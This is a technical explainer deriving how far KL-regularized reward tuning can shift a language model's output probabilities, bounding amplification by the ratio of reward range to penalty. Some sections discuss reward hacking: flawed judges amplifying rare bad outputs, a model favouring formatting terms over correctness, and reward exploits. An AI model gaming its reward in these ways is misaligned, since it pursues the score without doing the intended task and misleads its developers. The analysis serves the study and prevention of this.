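# Effective support and the amplification bound: how far reward tuning can shift what a language model says

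## The reweighting claim and why literal support cannot settle it

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It builds a text out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each step it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities for each of its tokens and for the marker that ends it. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a probability space over the set of all finite strings. In practice the distribution also depends on a prompt, which we hold fixed and omit from the notation below.

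Developers first train a language model on large bodies of text (pretraining), then usually tune it further, often by reward. A reward function gives each output y a number r(y), and training makes outputs with higher numbers more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a second model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right.

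A common claim is that reward tuning only reweights behaviors the starting model already had, making some more frequent and others rarer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that as long as the tuned model stays close to the starting model, tuning mainly redistributes behaviors in this way and creates no new capability. A theorem underlies the claim, but its usual form concerns texts of probability zero and puts almost no limit on how much tuning can change what a model says.

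### The objective

If one text scores higher than all others, a model that maximizes reward alone will output that text every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this is true even when the reward function captures exactly what people want. In practice, milder versions of the problem make output repetitive and less fluent. The common remedy is to penalize the model for drifting from the reference model, π0, which is the model before reward tuning. It may be a pretrained model or one that developers have already fine-tuned.

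The measure of drift is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, a sum over all texts:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y))

This is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the log of tuned probability over reference probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An event of probability e^-10, about 1 in 22,000, costs 10 nats: a tuned model that produced nothing but one text to which π0 gave that probability would stand at a KL divergence of exactly 10. The quantity to maximize is then

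J(π) = average reward under π − β KL(π, π0)

where β, the penalty coefficient, sets how much reward a nat of drift must earn to be worthwhile. A small β means a weak penalty.

Papers define β differently. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) and several others multiply the KL term by 1/β, so their β is the inverse of the one used here, and a large value means a weak penalty. Li and Liu follow the convention used here, although they call β an inverse temperature in one sentence when it is the temperature in their formula.

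Most questions about behavior concern events. An event is a set of texts that share a property, such as all correct answers to a question, and its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. Any particular long text is improbable, but an event containing many such texts can be likely. If a model writes 500 tokens and gives each a probability of one half, that exact text had a probability of about e^-347, even if the model answers the question correctly every time.

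### The tilted optimum and its proof

The best possible distribution for this objective has a closed form:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Each text keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the result so that it sums to one. (Z has to be finite, which a ceiling on the reward guarantees.) The name used here is the tilted optimum. The proof takes three lines. Solve the definition for the reward, put it into J, and cancel π0:

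r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π0(y))

J(π) = β log Z + β Σ π(y) [log(π*(y)/π0(y)) − log(π(y)/π0(y))]

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide, so J is largest only at π = π*. Li and Liu derive the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The proof covers all distributions over texts, but it does not establish whether a neural network can represent π* or whether a training run reaches it.

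A small example from Wu and colleagues, converted to the present convention, shows the trade-off between reward and drift. Suppose the reference model answers correctly with probability 0.1, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 1/ln 9, about 0.455. Then exp(1/β) is 9. Multiplying the correct answers' 0.1 by 9 gives 0.9, which equals the wrong answers' 0.9, so each has probability 0.5 after rescaling. The objective is then 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged reference model. A model that was always right would score 1 − 0.455 × ln 10, or about −0.05, because its drift penalty would exceed its reward.

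For any two texts a and b, Z drops out:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π0(a)/π0(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Two texts with equal reward keep exactly the same odds relative to each other as before tuning. So with a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal result of tuning moves probability from wrong answers to right ones and leaves the mix among the right ones unchanged. In this sense, "reweighting" is a definite prediction about proportions, but a much weaker one about what a model can or cannot come to say.

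### What the theorem about zeros rules out

The stronger version of the claim concerns support, the set of texts with probability above zero. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to widen exploration in RLVR, argues that exploration stays inside the reference support because the update multiplies the reference distribution. Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that the support of the RLVR-trained model lies within that of the base model, so a correct solution with zero probability under the base model stays undiscovered. They argue that a text the model never samples can never earn a reward. For the tilted optimum, the result follows directly from the formula, since π*(y) is proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/β). The exponential is positive for every finite reward, so π*(y) is zero exactly when π0(y) is zero, and the two distributions have the same literal support.

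No finite text lies outside the support of an ordinary language model. The network's last layer gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every finite text overall.

The spread of the logits limits how small that chance can get. Let V be the vocabulary size and R the difference between the highest and lowest logit at a given step. The lowest token's exponential is e^-R times the highest one's, and the total in the denominator is at most V times the highest, so each token has a probability of at least e^-R/V. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a spread of 30, the log-probability is at least −30 − 11.5 = −41.5 nats per token, or about −4,150 nats for a text of 100 tokens.

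That is a probability of roughly 1 in 10^1800. A billion machines, each drawing a billion texts a second for a billion years, would produce some 10^34 texts and almost certainly never produce this one. Typing tokens uniformly at random would be far more likely to produce it, at about −1,150 nats. The text is nevertheless in the literal support, so the theorem does not rule out tuning that makes it the model's most likely output. If this text gets a reward of 1, everything else gets 0, and β is about 1/4,150, the tilted optimum produces it half the time.

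The tilted optimum can be any distribution q that gives every text a positive probability, because setting the reward to r(y) = β log(q(y)/π0(y)) makes the formula return q. So every such distribution counts as a reweighting of the reference model, including the output of a far more capable model that someone else trained on other data. Li and Liu use the same construction to express supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate demonstrations, as reward tuning. As long as the reward can take any value, saying that tuning "only reweights" the model doesn't rule out any outcome.

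Those who make the claim mostly know this. Li and Liu call strict support "too weak" for judging capabilities and replace it with what a model can produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They still keep a final category for behaviors to which the base model gives no probability at all, though by their own remark about the softmax this category must be close to empty. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that exact zeros rarely occur in practice, and they use a small positive cutoff instead. The problem predates the dispute about reward tuning. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) uses a language model to discard candidate translations. Many models give every string some probability, so the paper's error measure would be meaningless if only translations with probability zero were discarded, and the paper also uses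 a cutoff to fix this.

### Where zeros are real

Some probabilities are exactly zero. Distinguishing these from tiny probabilities is useful because a report that tuning produced something "impossible" may depend on an exact zero.

The theorem about support has a practical effect in only one ordinary case, which is when an engineer masks a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, for example to forbid a word or to force the output into a valid data format. The softmax then gives that token a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model has the mask, the token's probability is also zero in the tilted optimum, whatever the reward.

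Sampling rules also create zeros. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both discard the rest and rescale. Wu and colleagues used a p of 0.95 when they measured how varied their models' answers were, so at each step the least likely tokens, which together held up to 5% of the probability, could not be sampled. These zeros come from the sampler, and the model's logits remain finite. If tuning moves a token from just outside the kept set to just inside it, texts that contain the token can go from impossible to possible without violating the theorem, because the full softmax always gave them a positive probability. With k = 1, top-k sampling leaves only one possible text for each prompt, so any tuning that changes even one word of that text has "expanded the support",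 though nobody would call the change a new capability.

Limited numerical precision can also turn a positive probability into zero. The smallest positive float16 number is about 6 × 10^-8, or −16.6 nats, so a token at the floor of −41.5 nats is rounded to zero in that format, though a 32-bit float can represent it. The probability of a whole text can be too small even for a 64-bit float, whose smallest positive value is about e^-744, so e^-4150 becomes zero. Software can avoid this by storing the logarithm, −4,150, instead. Such underflow is a property of the computation, but if it happens inside the sampler, the token will never appear.

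*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyzes methods that draw a fixed stock of samples from the reference model and weight them by reward. The resulting training target assigns zero probability to any text outside the stock, including text the reference model could produce. If correct answers have probability p, a stock of N samples misses them all with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Although the correct answers are in the model's literal support, whether training can use them depends on how large N is relative to 1/p.

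### The Bayesian reading

The best-known interpretation of the tilted optimum comes from Korbak and colleagues, who read it as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the tilted optimum is the posterior. To make this literal, their appendix introduces a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes", given a text, is exp(r(y)), which requires rewards of zero or less. If r(y) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the tilted optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Any reward with an upper bound can be made to meet the sign requirement, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z but not π*.

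At other values of β, the evidence counts 1/β times, so a smaller β gives it more weight. If one text has a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and another has a 0.5 chance, the odds between them shift by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 they shift by 1.8 to the tenth power, about 357, as though ten independent judges had each reported the same thing. *Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, describes the limit with no penalty, where the update is infinite and the evidence is treated as absolute truth.

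On this reading, tuning cannot introduce behavior that the prior excluded, because a posterior gives zero probability to anything with zero prior probability. Tuning can still exclude behavior that the prior allowed, because evidence can rule things out entirely. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse, where the target multiplies π0 by 1 for clean texts and by 0 for the others. (Their printed definition swaps the two values and, taken literally, would allow only texts that curse.) The reading also implies that texts with equal evidence keep their relative odds.

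A Bayesian posterior need not resemble the prior, since strong evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from one in a million to near certainty. Calling reward tuning "just conditioning" is therefore no reassurance about what the tuned model will do, unless one also says how strong the evidence was. Hubinger and colleagues recommend a bounded reward because it limits the size of the possible update. A high reward is also not necessarily evidence that an output is good. A learned reward is a proxy, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, and the formula treats a mistaken high score the same as a deserved one, so a model tuned against that reward can exploit its errors.

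The reading also describes a target, which a training run may miss. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a posterior from approximating it, and note that the posterior may lie outside what a given network design can represent. They also list an unexplained experimental finding, that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Hubinger and colleagues add that tuned models often settle on one way of earning reward and neglect equally good ones, which the tilted optimum would not do. They regard limiting results like this optimum as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues wanted to explain why the penalty preserves fluency and variety, and to argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models. They did not conclude that there is a ceiling on capability, although their paper is often cited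 in support of one.

To be falsifiable, the reweighting claim must include specific quantities. Two of these are the reward range Δ (the highest minus the lowest reward on the texts under consideration) and the penalty coefficient β, because the tilted optimum can multiply any probability by at most exp(Δ/β). The claim must also include the event's probability under the reference model and a threshold above which an event counts as probable enough to matter. An event with probability e^-10 under the reference model can become common once Δ/β is around 10. For the hundred-token text at the softmax floor to become common, Δ/β would have to exceed 4,000.

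## Compute the largest possible amplification

The ceiling exp(Δ/β) follows from the formula for the tilted optimum in two short steps. Dividing both sides of that formula by π0(y) gives the amplification factor of a single text:

π*(y)/π0(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, so Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. Putting this smallest possible Z into the formula gives the largest possible factor:

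π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp((r(y) − r_min)/β) ≤ exp(Δ/β)

This is the amplification bound. It depends only on the ratio of the reward range to the penalty coefficient β, not on the length of the text or the size of the network. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the bound unchanged. Readers therefore need to know the reward range as well as β to judge how far tuning can shift what a model says.

The derivation needs a finite reward range. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) explicitly assumes one and names this assumption as the main limitation of its results, because some reward functions have no upper limit. Sometimes the range is known in advance. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) tune a writing assistant to reduce how much its users have to edit. They measure editing with a penalty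 between zero and a fixed maximum, so Δ is at most that maximum.

### A tighter ceiling from the average reward

Replacing Z with exp(r_min/β) is wasteful, because it amounts to assuming that nearly everything the reference model writes earns the lowest reward. Jensen's inequality gives a better estimate. For a curve that bends upward, as the exponential does, the average of the curve's values is at least the curve's value at the average. So Z is at least exp(m0/β), where m0 is the mean reward of the reference model's outputs, and

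π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp((r(y) − m0)/β)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the reference model averages 0.6, and β is 0.1. Under the cruder bound, the best-scoring text can become at most exp(10), or about 22,000, times more likely. The Jensen form lowers this limit to exp(4), or about 55. When the reference model almost always fails, as on a math problem it solves once in a million attempts, m0 is practically equal to r_min and the improvement disappears.

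Another advantage of the Jensen form is that it needs only the text's own reward and the mean, m0. It still applies when rewards are unbounded, provided m0 and Z are finite. Anyone who can sample from the reference model can estimate m0, but the estimate must be accurate when β is small. At β = 0.01, an estimate 0.02 too high makes the ceiling too low by a factor of exp(2), about 7.

It also follows that a text scoring below the reference average always becomes rarer, and one scoring above it may too. The break-even reward, at which a text's probability stays the same, is β log Z, which is also the highest value the objective J can reach. In the earlier example, where the reference model was right 10% of the time and β was 0.455, the break-even reward was 0.27. If a few answers had earned partial credit of 0.2, too few to change Z noticeably, each would have lost about 14% of its probability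 despite scoring twice the average.

### The tilt erases nothing

The same argument works in the other direction. Z is at most exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward, so

π*(y)/π0(y) ≥ exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) ≥ exp(−Δ/β)

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, a harmful behavior that makes up 1% of the reference model's outputs keeps a probability of at least 1 in 2.2 million under the tilted optimum, even if the reward function gives it the lowest possible score. At that minimum, a model that answers a billion requests would show the behavior about 450 times. Removing a behavior entirely, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse, requires a reward of minus infinity, which makes Δ infinite.

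### Events rather than single texts

The tilt multiplies the probability of each text in an event by a factor between exp(−Δ/β) and exp(Δ/β). It multiplies the event's probability by the average of these factors, weighted by the texts' reference probabilities. This average lies between the same limits, so the event's probability grows by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β), however many texts the event contains.

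Although the limits are the same, working with single texts can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose a model can express a behavior in 10^40 different wordings, each with a reference probability of 10^-50. Together, the wordings have a reference probability of 10^-10. If Δ/β is 25, the bound allows amplification by a factor of up to 7.2 × 10^10, which is enough to make the behavior the model's usual output. But the same factor leaves each wording's probability below 10^-39, so someone who checked the wordings one at a time would conclude that the behavior is out of reach.

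Looking only at the most probable wording is no better, because that wording may account for almost none of the event's probability. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all correct completions to a question before applying a threshold.

### The odds form

Multiplying a probability by exp(Δ/β) can give a number above 1, which is no use as an estimate. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event E are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Let M(E) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs inside E, and M(not E) the same average over the outputs outside it. Z cancels, and

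odds of E under π* = odds of E under π0 × M(E) / M(not E)

Both averages lie between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β), so their ratio is at most exp(Δ/β). Tuning can therefore raise the odds of an event by at most that factor. If p is the event's reference probability and F stands for exp(Δ/β), this means

π*(E) ≤ pF / (1 − p + pF)

A reward of 1 for every text in E and 0 for every other text reaches this limit, because M(E) is then exp(1/β) and M(not E) is 1. So no smaller limit holds for every reward function with the same range. RLVR usually uses this kind of reward, with E as the set of correct answers. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues derive the same expression for the probability of a correct answer after tuning.

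At β = 1/ln 9, the value in their example, F is 9, so the example's starting odds of 1 to 9 become even, a success rate of 50%. A model that is right half the time starts at even odds and ends at 9 to 1, a success rate of 90%. The amplification factor is 5 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, but the odds rise ninefold in both.

For a 0/1 reward, the formula also gives the 1/β needed to reach a chosen success rate, which is the log of the target odds minus the log of the starting odds. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 90% requires a 1/β of 2.2 + 9.2 = 11.4 nats, or a β of about 0.088. Wu and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with at least the target success rate, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

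The formula is also exact for unwanted behavior. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified model with one good output and K bad ones, whose total probability is a small ε. A flawed automatic judge scores each bad output γ higher than the good one. Tuning against this judge multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β), so bad outputs become the majority once γ/β exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, they become the majority when β falls below about 0.145.

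Experts could label a sample of the model's ordinary outputs and correct the judge on the bad ones, but the sample can miss rare bad outputs that tuning would amplify. Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs, each with a reference probability of one in a million. After a million labels, about 370 would still be missing from the sample. At β = 0.05 the odds multiplier is about 4.9 × 10^8, so those 370 would make up more than 99.99% of what the tilted optimum produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general version of this result and propose drawing the labeled outputs from a distribution that gives more weight to outputs that tuning could make common.

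### The size of the factor

The table gives the bound for a reward range of 1. Its last column, derived from the odds form, shows the lowest reference probability from which an event can reach 50% under the tilted optimum.

| β | Δ/β in nats | Largest amplification factor | Lowest reference probability that can reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 4.5 × 10^-5 |
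| 0.04 | 25 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^-11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 3.7 × 10^-44 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 10^434 | about 10^-434 |

Halving β squares the maximum amplification factor, and dividing β by ten raises it to the tenth power. At β = 1, tuning can do little more than adjust the proportions of outputs that are already common under the reference model. At β = 0.001, it could make the model produce the 500-token text from the earlier example nearly every time, even though the reference model gives that text probability e^-347. At β = 0.01, tuning can raise a text's log-probability by at most 100 nats, so the probability of the same text would stay below e^-247.

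For example, suppose an event has a reference probability of 10^-10, which is a negative log-probability of 23 nats. The reward is 1 for texts in the event and 0 for all others, and β is 0.04. The odds multiplier is exp(25), or 7.2 × 10^10, so the odds rise from about 10^-10 to 7.2, and the probability becomes 7.2/8.2, or about 0.88. The actual amplification factor is 8.8 × 10^9, about an eighth of the ceiling, because the event now accounts for most of Z.

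The change happens over a narrow range of β. With the same event and reward, the tilted optimum produces the event about once in 450,000 attempts at β = 0.1, in 4.6% of attempts at β = 0.05 and in 88% at β = 0.04. At β = 0.03, it produces the event in all but about one in 30,000 attempts. A developer who lowers β in steps could see nothing unusual at one setting and find the behavior dominant two settings later.

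### When the ceiling is informative

The bound is useful only when Δ/β is smaller than the event's surprisal in nats, −log p, where p is the event's probability before tuning. In that case, the probability after tuning is at most exp(Δ/β − surprisal). For example, if Δ/β = 25, an event with a surprisal of 100 nats has a probability of at most e^-75 after tuning, so it will almost certainly never be observed. If the surprisal is smaller than Δ/β, the bound permits any probability up to 1, or very nearly 1 in the odds form, and rules out nothing of practical interest.

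Even then, the event may stay rare, because how close it gets to the bound depends on which other events earn high rewards. Suppose another event has a reference probability of 0.01 and earns the same top reward as the event of probability 10^-10. Equal rewards preserve relative odds, so the rarer event remains a hundred million times less likely than the other at every β, and its probability cannot rise above 10^-8.

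This case is an instance of a limit that does not depend on β. Z is at least exp(r(y)/β) times the reference probability of scoring r(y) or higher, so a text's amplification factor is at most 1 divided by that probability. If the reference model matches or beats a text's score in 1% of its outputs, the tilted optimum can make that text at most 100 times more likely. Only texts whose rewards the reference model almost never matches can therefore reach the very large factors in the table.

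All of these results concern the exact optimum, so a trained policy needs a test of its own.

The reward range must also cover the total reward for a complete output. When a model receives a reward at each of many steps, a small range per step can add up to a large total. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a minimal example. At every step, an agent chooses between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. The reference policy picks each with equal probability, and the episode ends at a random time. The optimal policy picks the rewarded action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), which is 0.73 at β = 1, so each rewarded step multiplies the likelihood by 1.46. After 100 such steps, the factor is about 3 × 10^16. Because an episode can be arbitrarily long, the amplification has no upper bound, even though the reward at each step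 is at most 1. This problem does not arise when a model receives a single score for its final answer.

### How far the whole distribution can move

The KL divergence between the tilted optimum and the reference model is the average of the log amplification factor over the tuned model's outputs. Every log factor is at most Δ/β, so the average is too:

KL(π*, π0) ≤ Δ/β

When the penalty is strong, a quadratic bound is much tighter:

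KL(π*, π0) ≤ Δ²/(8β²)

To prove it, one can turn the reward up gradually. Let λ run from 0 to 1/β, and let π_λ be the distribution proportional to π0(y) exp(λr(y)). At λ = 0 this is the reference model, and at λ = 1/β it is the tilted optimum. Write Z(λ) for the normalizer, m(λ) for the mean reward under π_λ and V(λ) for the variance of the reward. Averaging the log factor over π_λ gives

KL(π_λ, π0) = λ m(λ) − log Z(λ)

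Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this equation from a more general one and notes that the derivative of log Z(λ) is m(λ). Differentiating once more shows that the derivative of m(λ) is V(λ). The derivative of the KL divergence is then m(λ) + λV(λ) − m(λ), which is λV(λ), and since the divergence starts at zero,

KL(π*, π0) = ∫ λ V(λ) dλ, from λ = 0 to λ = 1/β

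The variance V(λ) is no greater than the rewards' average squared distance from any fixed point, including the middle of the reward range. No reward is further than Δ/2 from the middle, so V(λ) is at most Δ²/4. This bound is Popoviciu's inequality, which Dandapanthula and colleagues use to limit the error of a corrected judge. The integral of λ from 0 to 1/β is 1/(2β²), and multiplying by Δ²/4 gives Δ²/(8β²).

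The two bounds cross at Δ/β = 8. At Δ/β = 1, the quadratic bound is 0.125 nats and the linear bound is 1 nat. At Δ/β = 25, the quadratic bound is 78 nats, so the linear bound of 25 nats is tighter. The true divergence in the worked case above is 19.8 nats.

Since λV(λ) is never negative, the divergence never decreases as β shrinks, but with a 0/1 reward it has a limit. As β approaches zero, the tilted optimum approaches the reference model conditional on success. Wu and colleagues show that the divergence of this conditional distribution is −log p, where p is the original success rate. For a task the model already solves 10% of the time, this limit is 2.3 nats. A small measured divergence on easy tasks is therefore poor evidence that the penalty was strong, because the divergence would be small even with an extremely weak penalty.

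Limiting the KL divergence, which is the average log amplification, also does not limit the largest amplification factor. Suppose a distribution produces one text of reference probability e^-1000 once in every thousand outputs and otherwise follows the reference model. Its KL divergence is only about 1 nat, but it amplifies that text by a factor of about e^993. The tilted optimum at Δ/β = 25 could not amplify any text that much, although its KL divergence may be much larger.

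In reinforcement learning theory, the largest ratio of new to old probability is called a coverage constant, and many proofs assume it is finite. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* describes a strict version of this assumption that must hold for every policy. For a language model, that constant would be enormous, because one possible policy is to output the least likely text every time. For the tilted optimum alone, a constant of exp(Δ/β) suffices. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also measures coverage by the chi-squared divergence, which equals the tuned model's average amplification factor minus 1. This divergence is therefore at most exp(Δ/β) − 1, and it is far more sensitive than the KL divergence to a few greatly amplified texts.

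### The same inequality in differential privacy

The amplification bound compares a tuned model with an untuned one, but the proof also covers two models tuned from the same reference with the same β and different rewards, r and s. Each model is a tilt of the other by the difference in rewards, so any event's probability differs between them by at most a factor of exp(D/β), where D is the range of r − s. The original bound is the case where s is constant.

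Small errors in a reward function can therefore have large effects. If a learned reward is off by at most 0.1 in either direction, D can be as large as 0.2, and at β = 0.04 the probabilities that the resulting model and the intended one give to some events can differ by a factor of exp(5), about 150. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves a related bound that uses an average instead of the maximum, so a large error counts only in proportion to how often the ideally tuned model gives that output.

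Privacy researchers rely on the same inequality. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of exp(ε). A standard way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism, introduced by McSherry and Talwar in 2007. It scores each possible output using the data and picks an output with probability proportional to exp(ε × score/(2S)), where S is the most that one record can change any score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the tilted optimum generalizes this mechanism by adding the factor π0. The exponents match when β = 2S/ε. One record changes each score by between −S and S, so D is at most 2S and exp(D/β) is at most exp(ε).

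Zhang and colleagues use the connection to show that an output sampled from a KL-regularized optimum can be private without any added noise. Their guarantee depends on how much one person's feedback can change the reward, while the amplification bound depends on the full range of rewards, so the two can differ enormously at the same β. Suppose one person's feedback can change any reward by at most 0.001, and rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.04, ε is 0.05, so no individual's feedback can raise the probability of any event by more than a factor of about 1.05. The tuning as a whole can raise it by a factor of 7.2 × 10^10.

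## Find the reward range and penalty that actually apply

Papers on reward tuning with a penalty usually report β but rarely report the reward range Δ. For the most common kind of learned reward, nobody chose a range, and the training data don't determine one.

### Scores learned from comparisons

An RLHF reward model learns from recorded choices between two responses to a prompt. The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response a score and sets

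P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The difference between two scores is therefore a log-odds. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response is chosen 73% of the time, a gap of 5 means 99.3%, and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. The formula doesn't limit the size of the gap.

As in the Bayesian reading, the tilt raises these odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model is equally likely to write a and b, and raters prefer a by 3 to 1, the tilted optimum at β = 0.1 is 3^10 = 59,049 times as likely to write a as b. Tuning would turn this moderate preference into a near-total one even if the reward model were perfectly accurate.

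Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, even if each prompt gets a different constant. As noted earlier, such a constant also cancels out of the tilted optimum, so Δ has to be measured within a single prompt. If the scores for one prompt run from −3 to 1 and those for another from 6 to 10, the pooled scores have a range of 13, but Δ is 4 for each prompt.

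The scale of the scores does matter. Multiplying every reward by s has the same effect as dividing β by s, since both give exp(s × r/β). If a developer copies β = 0.05 from a paper but their reward model's scores are three times as spread out as the paper's, their effective β is about 0.017. Two reward models can differ this much in scale even if they rank every pair of responses identically.

### Verifiers, sums and steps

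With an automatic check, the scoring rule determines Δ. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 has Δ = 1, and the previous section's odds formula applies exactly. But many training rewards add other terms to the check.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trains small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward gives up to 2 points for a correct answer, 0.5 if the answer is an integer, 1 for following the required format exactly, 1 for following it apart from whitespace, and 0.5 for matching tags, so the reward range Δ is 5. The runs with a KL penalty use β = 0.05, which makes Δ/β 100 nats. Assuming a 0/1 verifier would have given 20 nats.

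Formatting accounts for 60 of these 100 nats, so the ideal result of tuning depends more on formatting than on correctness, at least for a model that starts out poor at both. Ackermann and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model without any penalty. It concentrated on the formatting terms and solved 52.1% of the test problems, compared with 56.2% when they penalized large gradients. With a KL penalty it solved only 44.2%, so that penalty did not fix the problem.

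When a reward is a sum of several terms, its range is at most the sum of their ranges. It can be smaller if no output earns the top score on every term, as when one term rewards detail and another rewards brevity. Rewards also add up over time, and the agent in the previous section had no finite Δ because its episodes could last indefinitely. If the number of steps is capped, Δ is at most the cap times the range per step. An agent that can earn 0.1 for each of up to 200 successful tool calls has Δ = 20, so at β = 0.05, Δ/β is 400 nats.

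### What transformations do to the range

Developers often transform a learned score before training on it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several such transformations. A small example shows how each affects Δ. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model's outputs for a prompt have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A poor output scores −2, a typical one scores 0, a good one scores 2, and a reward exploit (an output that scores high without doing what the reward was meant to measure) scores 12. The last two columns each give the change in log-odds, in nats, between two of these outputs.

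| Transformation | Range over all texts | Δ/β for the four outputs | Good over typical | Exploit over good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 140 | 20 | 100 |
| Whitening: subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | No limit | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Clipping to one standard deviation either side of the mean | 4 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Min-max: rescale so the lowest score is 0 and the highest 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
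| Log-sigmoid, centered on the 85th percentile of reference scores | No lower limit | 41 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Sigmoid, centered on a reference response's score of 0 | 1 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Whitening only changes the scale of the rewards. Dividing scores by 2 is the same as doubling β, and an output 100 standard deviations above the mean stays there. Whitening is useful because it gives β a consistent meaning, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, measured in standard deviations of reward.

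If the training code divides rewards by a standard deviation that it recalculates during training, the effective β changes as well. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group. Its original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. With a 0/1 reward and one correct answer in a group of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the reward and cuts the effective β to a third. With four correct answers, it only halves β. So the penalty is weakest on problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant without this division, so their β doesn't need this correction.

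Min-max scaling guarantees a range of 1, but one extreme output can shrink the differences between all the other rewards. In the example, removing the exploit would raise the good output's gain over the typical one from 1.4 nats to 5. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound of 0 and no lower bound. The upper bound limits amplification, since the Jensen form of the bound needs only the highest reward and the mean, but the tilt can still suppress a bad output without limit.

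### The evidence on bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. After one pass through the training data, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the tuned model's answers with those of the model before reward tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. After a correction for length, the tuned model won 0.1% of comparisons with the raw reward, 70.8% with the sigmoid, 67.0% with min-max scaling, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid, 0.03% with whitening, and 0.00% with clipping.

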